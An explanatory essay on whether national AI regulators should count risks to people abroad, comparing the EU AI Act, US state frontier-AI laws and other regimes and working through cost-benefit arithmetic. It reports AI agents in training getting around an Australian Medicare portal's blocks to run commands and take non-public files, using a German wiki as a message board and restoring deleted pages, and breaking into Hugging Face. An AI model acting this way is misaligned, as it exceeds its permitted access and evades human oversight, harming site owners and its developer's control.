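# Whether national AI regulators should weigh risks borne by foreigners

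## What does it mean for a regulator to weigh risks to foreigners?

A national AI regulator is a public body with legal power over the companies that develop or supply artificial intelligence in one country. It answers to that country's legislature and courts, and its usual task is to protect that country's people. The leading AI companies are based in a few countries, but people almost everywhere use their systems and can be harmed by them. A regulator that weighs risks to foreigners considers possible harm to people abroad when it makes decisions. It might require a safeguard, delay a release or open an inquiry partly because of what could happen to people who live abroad and cannot vote in the regulator's country.

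### What a regulator does

The law gives each regulator a mandate, meaning its purposes, powers and limits. The wording of the statute matters because an agency charged with protecting "the public" and one charged with protecting "the nation's consumers" could have the same powers but owe attention to different people.

A regulator's daily work is mainly to set duties for developers, evaluate their models (or appoint someone who can), and take in reports when something goes wrong. Some regulators may also hold a model back or allow its release only on conditions.

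Australia's government, for example, announced a dedicated AI safety regulator on 10 November 2026. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the regulator could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute, an office inside the industry department, would assess the models. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News, citing the Guardian, listed six duties under consideration in *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. Developers would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, find and manage serious risks, notify the government quickly of incidents, give independent evaluators access, publish a safety framework, and respond as standards change.

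These are still plans, with legislation due in 2027. The government review behind them asks ministers only to "consider" mandatory incident reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

### How harm crosses the border

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2026) counts an AI harm as cross-border when its effects, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state. Such harms range from damage to one person's reputation to mass death, and they can cross borders in quite different ways.

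The most familiar way AI risks reach foreigners is through ordinary internet access. Developers let customers send requests to a model on the company's own servers, or they publish the model for anyone to download. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that either way, the effect is immediately global. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada joined an investigation into how OpenAI, the US company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, handled the personal information of people in Canada. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely tied him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim went no further, but it raised the questions of which country's courts would hear it and which country's law would apply. Supply chains make responsibility harder to assign. If a company in Southeast Asia builds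 a medical chatbot on a free American model and the chatbot gives bad advice, local law can reach the local company, but the American supplier's responsibility remains unsettled.

Third parties can also misuse AI to harm people abroad. The developer intends no harm, and the culprit may live in neither the developer's country nor the victim's. Trager and colleagues mention deceptive emails written with AI's help, which can target people in any country, and chemical or biological agents that someone designs with AI in one place and releases in another. They also expect that outsiders may copy proprietary models against the owners' wishes, which would put the models beyond the developers' controls. In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, warned that state-backed and other hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger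 scale. According to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026), the agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, a rise of 80%, though the total doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

A newer way for AI to harm people abroad doesn't require a malicious user. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, browsing websites, running code and using other software. Developers sometimes train and test agents with a live internet connection before release, which lets the agents act on computers outside the test environment. OpenAI's agents did this on a German wiki, which they used as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE, they first wrote to it on 24 May. A moderator noticed the edits in June and began deleting them, and the agents responded by putting up backup pages. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors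 from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site. OpenAI had classified the behaviour as a research matter rather than a security one. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI later promised a framework for reporting such incidents, some safety researchers objected that a voluntary one would not be enough.

The last route is loss of control, in which a developer can no longer correct or shut down a system that is acting against its wishes. The German wiki was not a case of this, since the editing stopped. Loss of control matters here because of its possible scale. Tran's catastrophic possibilities include military or nuclear systems that start or escalate a conflict on their own, though Tran notes that experts dispute how likely such events are and how they would happen. If one happened, where the developer was based would be a poor guide to where the victims lived.

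### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Researchers look up aggregate figures on the agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

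The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, then turned to the Medicare portal. Between about four and five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States, which is why press reports give two dates), it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved both public and non-public files, and wrote to the server. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, later said that the portal had been refusing the agent's requests and that the agent "found a way around those blocks".

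Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began searching its records for other victims. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had logged the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after discovering it, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine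 days after the email arrived.

Albanese disclosed the incident from New York on 24 September. It may have been the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. But some details remain uncertain. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but in its public statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, at first described the agents' contact with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal". OpenAI then disclosed in its statement that its agents had used an exposed access key on one of those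 sites, a Victorian health reporting system, and that it could not say how much of the information should have been accessible.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, he opened with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical people to contact. He told the committee that OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and that the week before it had alerted the New South Wales government to a further hack within 48 hours.

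At the hearing, Kwon accepted that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, and he supported mandatory reporting. Australia's knowledge of the breach therefore depended on a foreign company's willingness to search its own records and disclose what it found. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted against its intentions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

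In September, the Australian government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. The responsible minister also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of the most advanced models, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* connects this step with the breach. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but it has not released the full report. Besides the new regulator, the recommendations include work on a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

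Australia has not prosecuted OpenAI. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says the hack broke no current law, but the police answer does not establish that, and Albanese avoided the question when reporters asked.

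The country that suffered the intrusion took all of these measures afterwards. An American regulator would have been far better placed to supervise OpenAI's training runs in June, while they were under way.

### The terms, and four separate questions

In the Medicare case, the United States was the source state, the country that hosts and regulates the developer whose activity creates the risk. Australia was the affected state, whose people bore that risk without controlling the regulator. A country can be a source state for one risk and an affected state for another. The political complaint behind these terms, as Trager and colleagues write, is that everyone has a stake in AI governance but not everyone has meaningful representation in it.

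An exported risk falls mainly on people outside the source state. The intrusion into the Medicare portal is an example, since Americans had almost nothing at stake in Australian medical statistics. A shared risk also falls on the source state's own people. For instance, a contagious pathogen designed with an American model's help could spread through Ohio as well as Victoria. Whether a risk counts as exported or shared depends on how broadly the regulator defines it. Taken alone, the Medicare intrusion was an exported risk, but it came from the practice of running experimental agents with access to the open internet. That practice also led to the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, so its risk was shared.

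The word "standing" has two meanings in this debate. In welfare analysis, people have standing if the analyst counts their gains and losses when assessing a policy. Legal standing is the right to bring a claim before a given court or agency. The Australian mayor would have needed legal standing to sue OpenAI even if a regulator had counted the harm to his reputation. An American agency could also count every Australian's loss in full while American law gave no Australian the right to challenge its decision.

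For people with standing in welfare analysis there is still the matter of degree. The foreign weight, *w*, is the value that a regulator gives to a loss abroad relative to the same loss at home. It runs from 0, where foreign losses are ignored, to 1, where they are equal to domestic ones:

counted loss = loss at home + *w* × loss abroad

Suppose that releasing a model would cause 10 deaths at home and 100 abroad, on average. If the regulator gives each foreign death a weight of *w* relative to a domestic one, it counts 10 deaths when *w* = 0, 35 when *w* = 0.25, and 110 when *w* = 1. It can then compare the total with the cost of a safeguard. An agency that has never considered *w* still applies one in effect, and that weight is 0 if its analysts leave foreign losses out of the calculation.

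Asking a regulator to "take foreigners into account" could mean several things. Suppose that in the spring of 2026 an American regulator had been reviewing OpenAI's plan to train unreleased agents on the live internet.

- **May it count foreign harm?** This is about permission: whether its officials could lawfully list break-ins at foreign government websites among the costs of the plan, or whether their statute ruled that out.
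- **Must it?** A duty goes further. If one existed, leaving the foreign break-ins out would be a legal error, although it might still be an error that no Australian had the legal standing to challenge.
- **How heavily?** This asks for the value of *w*. A bare duty to consider foreign harm does not fix it, since officials can consider a loss and then give it almost no weight.
- **With what powers?** The regulator might be able to inspect OpenAI's logs, require live monitoring of training runs, or order the company to warn Services Australia. It might be able to do none of these.

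A regulator can weigh foreign risks in one of these senses but not another. Services Australia would still have waited until 10 September if the regulator had counted foreign losses equally with domestic ones (*w* = 1) but had no power to compel notification. A rule requiring developers to warn every victim, in any country, within 48 hours would have helped Australia even if the agency enforcing it gave foreign losses no weight in any other decision.

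## Whom do today's AI laws and agencies protect?

AI laws rarely mention foreigners, but they can still exclude people abroad through the definition of harm, the threshold at which duties begin, the list of officials who receive reports, or the range of products covered. A law can include people abroad on one of these points and exclude them on another. California's law, for example, counts a death in Melbourne the same as a death in Sacramento, but allows the state to forward its incident reports only to American officials.

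### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed of these laws. Its purpose clause, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". The phrase "in the Union" could describe either the effects or the systems. If it describes the systems, the clause also covers software running in Spain that harms people in Morocco.

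The duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, depend on the definition of "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk that is specific to these models' most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale through the companies building on them, and has "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

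This list doesn't limit the victims to Europeans, but the reference to the Union market may do so indirectly. Suppose criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals in a small country in southern Africa, killing 2,000 patients. On a strict reading, the definition covers that risk only if the deaths would also have a significant impact on the European market, which they probably would not. On a looser reading, a model that millions of Europeans use already has that impact through its reach, so it doesn't matter where the deaths occur.

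Article 55 of the Act favours the strict reading, because it requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists major accidents and serious consequences for public health as examples of systemic risks, with no geographical limit. The choice of reading matters mainly for exported risks. An engineered pandemic would disrupt the European market wherever it began, so the Act covers it on either reading.

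The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes each risk by what a model could do or help someone do, so developers who follow it will study many of the most serious dangers to foreigners, whichever reading of the Act is right.

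The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is more open. It includes "the death of a person", serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and it has no residence requirement. The drafters could have added one, since the same article's definition of a "widespread infringement" refers to individuals "residing in at least two Member States".

Under the EU's AI Act, incident reports go to European authorities. Developers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. If the incident occurred in Kenya, there is no such authority, and the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the Kenyan government.

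The Act would probably not have applied to the model even if a European company had caused the Medicare intrusion. The European Commission's text excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into the portal.

### The export ban that Parliament proposed

Under Article 2, the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, along with some foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the Union. It does not cover European products sold only abroad. "Placing on the market" means first making a product available on the Union market, so a company in Lyon that sells a system only in Brazil has not placed it on the market.

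In June 2023 the European Parliament tried to close part of this gap. Its negotiating text would have extended Article 2 to providers who supplied prohibited AI systems outside the Union, if the provider or distributor was located inside it. Article 5 prohibits practices including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment) and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Parliament reasoned, in an amended recital, that practices the Union found unacceptable because of their effect on fundamental rights were unacceptable elsewhere too. The clause was dropped in negotiations with the member states' governments, and the final Act has no equivalent.

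Amnesty International called this a double standard, since European companies could go on profiting abroad from technology that the EU considered too harmful to use at home. The argument holds even if foreigners are given less weight than Europeans. A social-scoring system can do the same damage to a person in Jakarta as to one in Milan, so giving foreigners even modest weight would justify some burden on selling it in Jakarta. The final Act imposes none.

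The clause may also not have belonged in this law. The Act rests on the EU's powers over its internal market and data protection, whereas export controls usually rest on its trade powers. Under a 2021 EU regulation, exporters of surveillance technology may already need a licence if their products could be used for repression. A ban might also achieve little if buyers could get the same product outside the EU.

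Article 5 would also have been hard to apply to exports because it sometimes prohibits a use rather than a product. Police in the EU may scan faces in public places in real time only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and only with authorisation, but companies may still sell the equipment. To apply the same rule to exports, officials would have had to judge how a foreign police force intended to use the equipment and whether that country's safeguards were good enough.

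These objections are much weaker for a product made only for a prohibited purpose, such as social scoring. But the proposal would not have covered general-purpose models, so it would not have helped the hospital patients in southern Africa.

### California, New York and Illinois

The most specific American duties come from three states. Their laws apply to "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state's House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and complained that Congress had not passed anything similar,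 the Springfield Business Journal reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three use the same definition of "catastrophic risk", which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

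- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

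None of the laws limits the victims to people in the state or the country. The definition refers to "people" without mentioning residents or citizens, and to "property" without specifying a location. Fifty-one deaths in Lagos would therefore meet the threshold, just as they would in Los Angeles. New York's original version set a higher threshold, "critical harm", which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people.

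The property threshold protects people in rich places more than people in poor ones. A cyberattack that ruined most businesses in a poor country might cause less than $1 billion in damage, while a much milder attack on one rich city could cause more. All three laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion affects foreigners most, because they are more likely than Americans to be harmed by US military operations.

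The rules on reporting are less open to foreigners. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours once they have good reason to believe that an incident has happened. The California and Illinois laws allow officials to pass these reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but do not list foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which could include foreign agencies such as Services Australia.

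A separate rule may help foreigners in an emergency. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in any of the three states must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The laws give law enforcement and public safety agencies "with jurisdiction" as examples, which would include the Melbourne police if people there were in danger. But the rule also includes the phrase "as required by law", and a developer could argue that this limits the duty to authorities that another law already requires it to warn.

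The Medicare intrusion would almost certainly have fallen below all of these reporting thresholds. A critical safety incident normally involves death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The only exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The agent in June got past the portal's defences, but nothing published so far suggests that it deceived OpenAI. An identical break-in at a health agency in Sacramento would also have gone unreported, so the obstacle for Australia was the severity threshold, not its people's nationality.

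The states also differ over models that developers sell only abroad. The New York State Senate text applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. California has no such clause, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that New York's may help the law survive a constitutional challenge over interstate trade. Illinois applies a similar limit to the duty to file a disclosure statement with the state, but not to the duties on safety frameworks and incidents. The RAISE Act would cover a company that trained a model in New York and sold it only in Asia, whereas the EU's AI Act would not cover a European company that did the same.

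### Federal agencies and orders

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. The closest thing to a federal AI regulator, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says AI has the potential to "enhance U.S. economic and national security". The centre's duties, which SSTI lists from the same announcement, include assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and evaluating capabilities "that may pose risks to national security", with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and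 chemical weapons. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the centre's webpage, it also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since changed its name again, but its webpage, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes evaluations of risks to national security. The centre also leads a taskforce on testing AI, which had members from more than ten federal agencies by May 2026. NIST says the taskforce aims to address national security concerns and strengthen American leadership in AI.

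This mission covers shared risks fairly well. If the centre finds that a model can help someone build a biological weapon and the developer fixes the problem, people in every country are safer. But the centre has little reason under this mission to look for exported risks, such as an AI agent's tendency to break into foreign statistics portals, unless the same behaviour also threatens American networks.

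Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the same priorities. According to Slaughter and May, its policy is to secure American government and private computer systems, protect American intellectual property and develop the country's AI capabilities. It calls for a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before wider release. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The firm's account does not mention harm to people abroad.

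A more powerful agency may follow. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model.

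Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deployment in the United States. That condition would not apply to models that a company used only internally or sold only abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations article also predicts that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the arbiter of international standards.

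### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain's institute began with the widest stated purpose of any of these bodies. When the government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and moved the emphasis to national security and crime. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new focus would protect British citizens and those of Britain's allies. The institute has since described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That description doesn't limit who may benefit, though it no longer mentions humanity. The institute is a research body without regulatory powers, so the new wording didn't change any company's legal duties.

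South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, aims to protect the rights and dignity of the country's people, improve their lives and strengthen national competitiveness. Article 4 extends the law to actions abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. The law has no matching clause for Korean systems that affect users elsewhere.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services exclude almost all exports. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The rules would therefore not cover a Chinese company that sold a chatbot only in Africa.

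China's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader in scope. Its first edition, published in September 2024, included the risk that AI might try to seize control from humans, a danger not confined to any one country. But the framework is guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

The table compares the binding laws. The last column concerns a model or system that a company based in the jurisdiction sells or uses only in other countries.

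| Law | Whose harm counts | Harm threshold | Who must hear of an incident | Sold or used only abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Anyone's, but the risk must have a significant impact on the Union market | No number of victims | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Anyone's | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | No exclusion in the text |
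| New York RAISE Act | Anyone's | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Covered if developed or operated partly in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Anyone's | Same as California | State emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours | No general exclusion; the duty to file a disclosure statement needs a link to Illinois |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | The purpose clause refers to the country's own people | No number of victims | Large-model developers report on their safety measures to the science ministry | No clause covering it |
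| China's generative AI rules (2023) | National security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations | None | Providers report illegal content to the authorities | Not covered |

### How officials apply a law that is silent on nationality

A law that doesn't mention nationality can still protect mainly the people at home, depending partly on who applies it. Developers in the three American states must use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. If a company left foreign deaths out of its assessment and then said a model posed no catastrophic risk, it could be making a materially misleading statement, which all three laws forbid. The attorney general in New York or Illinois could seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

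Officials have far more freedom. The Office of Emergency Services exists to prepare California for disasters, and its counterpart in Illinois is also the state's homeland security office. Staff in either office could reasonably decide that a risk to people in Lagos is outside their job, and no clause requires them to address it. The attorneys general who enforce the laws answer to voters in their own states and can't pursue every violation. The New York and Illinois laws also rule out a private right of action, so if the attorney general chose not to act against a developer, no victim, American or foreign, could use those laws to sue it.

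The legislatures' stated reasons may also support a narrow reading, under which the laws cover only harm at home. The findings in California's law mention benefits "for Californians" and protection of "the public", which a court or agency could take to mean the public of California. Many American courts also presume that a statute deals with conditions at home unless its text shows otherwise. But the findings also refer to "collective safety", and the definition of catastrophic risk is so broad that a court or agency would have to add words to it to read it narrowly.

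There is little evidence yet of what officials do in practice. The clearest example is from June 2026, when the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended access for everyone. Slaughter and May reports that more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, except those on non-American organisations' use of Mythos.

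In this case the government treated foreigners as a possible source of danger. The order is weak evidence of how officials would value foreign victims, since it concerned who could use the models. But the blanket shutdown protected foreigners more than the order itself would have. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, Americans would have kept access to models whose safeguards the government distrusted, and could have used them against people abroad.

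The state laws have produced no comparable record. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. The laws call for anonymised and aggregated information about incidents but don't require the states to publish where victims lived.

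## Would a self-interested country need to count foreigners?

A country that cared only about its own people would still take many precautions that protect foreigners, because the worst AI risks threaten its own people too. How many it would take depends mainly on its size and on how other governments respond.

### The decision rule

Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp. The disaster would cost the source state *D* and the rest of the world *F*. The precaution costs *C* at home and *G* abroad, where *G* includes the benefits that foreigners get late, or never get, because a developer delays or restricts a model. A regulator that gives foreigners the weight *w* should take the precaution if

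Δp(*D* + *wF*) > *C* + *wG*

When *w* = 0, the regulator ignores *F* and *G* and compares Δp*D* with *C*. Rearranging the rule makes it easier to see when that matters:

(Δp*D* − *C*) + *w*(Δp*F* − *G*) > 0

The first bracket is the home country's net gain and the second is everyone else's. Whatever the value of *w*, the precaution passes if both are positive and fails if both are negative, so *w* can change the answer only when one side gains and the other loses.

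For example, suppose monitoring training runs would cost American developers $30 million and prevent, on average, $10 million of damage at home and $200 million abroad. The United States would lose $20 million on balance and foreigners would gain $200 million, so the precaution passes if *w* is above 0.1.

Counting foreigners can also lead a regulator to reject a precaution. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to delay a medical model by six months. At home, the delay would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $4 billion. Abroad, it would prevent $2 billion of harm but cost $20 billion, because the model would help most in countries with few doctors. A regulator that ignored foreigners would order the delay, but one that gave effects abroad more than a third of the weight of effects at home would not.

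The US Forest Service faced a choice of this kind in 2015, when it assessed new coal mines on federal land in Colorado. According to Howard and Schwartz's *Think Global* (2017), the agency's draft showed that the mines were acceptable or neutral if it counted only climate damage to Americans, but that leaving the coal in the ground might be better if it counted damage to everyone. The agency proposed letting the mines go ahead. In the final version a year later, it presented only the global costs, but it also lowered its emissions forecast and still favoured the mines. As in this case, a change in *w* can matter less than a change in the other numbers.

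Regulators often choose how strict to make a rule rather than whether to have one, and in those cases *w* matters more often. An agency that counts only its own people stops adding safeguards once the next one would cost the country more than the country would gain from it. If that next safeguard would also help foreigners, even a small positive weight justifies making the rule a little stricter.

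### A shared risk, with numbers

The most extreme shared risk is a disaster that would kill everyone, both inside and outside the source state. American agencies compare deaths with money by using the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to each expected death avoided. They derive it from what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or the extra wages they accept for a slightly higher risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current value at $14.2 million.

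With 340 million residents, *D* is about $4.8 quadrillion. If *w* = 0, a precaution that costs $50 billion at home and nothing abroad therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of the disaster by about 1 in 97,000. This is equivalent to each American paying $147 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 97,000.

For a country of 5 million people, the same $50 billion precaution breaks even at about 1 in 1,400. The table shows how the break-even point changes as the weight given to foreigners rises, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion and the same value for every life.

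| Foreign weight | Country of 340 million | Country of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 119,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 234,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 2.3 million |

A weight of 0.01 barely affects the large country's decision, but it makes the small country willing to pay for a reduction in risk about 17 times smaller. So a small source state has much more reason than the United States to ask whether its regulator counts foreigners. (The comparison holds the bill fixed. A small country with a small AI industry would usually face a smaller one.)

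For the United States, a precaution that cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 would pass easily even if foreigners were given no weight. One that cut it by 1 in a million would pass only if their weight, *w*, were at least about 0.4. The choice of *w* therefore matters for expensive precautions with small or uncertain effects, which could include many proposals for frontier AI.

The calculation counts only deaths, so it gives no value to future generations, and it ignores disasters that fall short of killing everyone. It also treats the benefit as immediate. If the benefit arrived in ten years and the agency discounted it by 7% a year, the American break-even point would be about 1 in 49,000.

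The value of a statistical life is also unreliable for measuring very large losses. The $4.8 quadrillion is more than 150 times what the American economy produces in a year, so Americans could never pay it. The figure makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability. This is reasonable when the result is $147 a person, an amount people do spend on safety. But in the small country, the precaution costs $10,000 a person, and many people who would pay $147 for a small reduction in risk would not pay 68 times as much for a reduction 68 times larger.

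Agencies also don't always use the official value. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a monetary value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The agency said its past estimates were too uncertain, and estimates of AI risk are far more uncertain than estimates of deaths from air pollution.

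### Exported risks

For an exported risk, *D* is close to zero and the rule simplifies to Δp*wF* > *C* + *wG*. If *w* is also zero, the regulator should refuse any precaution that costs anything.

In the hypothetical attack on hospitals in southern Africa, 2,000 patients die. Suppose an American developer could lower the attack's probability by one percentage point with a $5 million safeguard. That would prevent 20 deaths on average, a benefit of $284 million at the American value per life. A foreign weight of 0.02 would be enough to justify the safeguard, but with no foreign weight the regulator would reject it however little it cost.

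The result also depends on how the regulator values a foreign life. The value of a statistical life is lower in poorer countries because it reflects what people can afford to pay. An agency could therefore say that foreigners count equally and still assign a low value to their lives. If officials valued each patient at $500,000 instead of $14.2 million, the safeguard would need a weight of 0.5.

In practice, *D* is rarely exactly zero. According to Howard and Schwartz, American officials who estimated the global damage from carbon emissions argued that harm elsewhere can quickly reach the United States through trade, migration, disease and security threats. Harm from a mass attack on hospitals abroad could spread in the same way. Foreign governments can also retaliate, as Australia's plans for tougher rules after the Medicare intrusion suggest. An American agency that gave no weight to harm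 to Australians might still want to prevent the next intrusion to protect American companies' business in Australia. This motive is weaker when the victims' country has a small market and little diplomatic influence.

### Is ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing global catastrophes even if it counts only Americans. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. That would give the average American about a 1%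 chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

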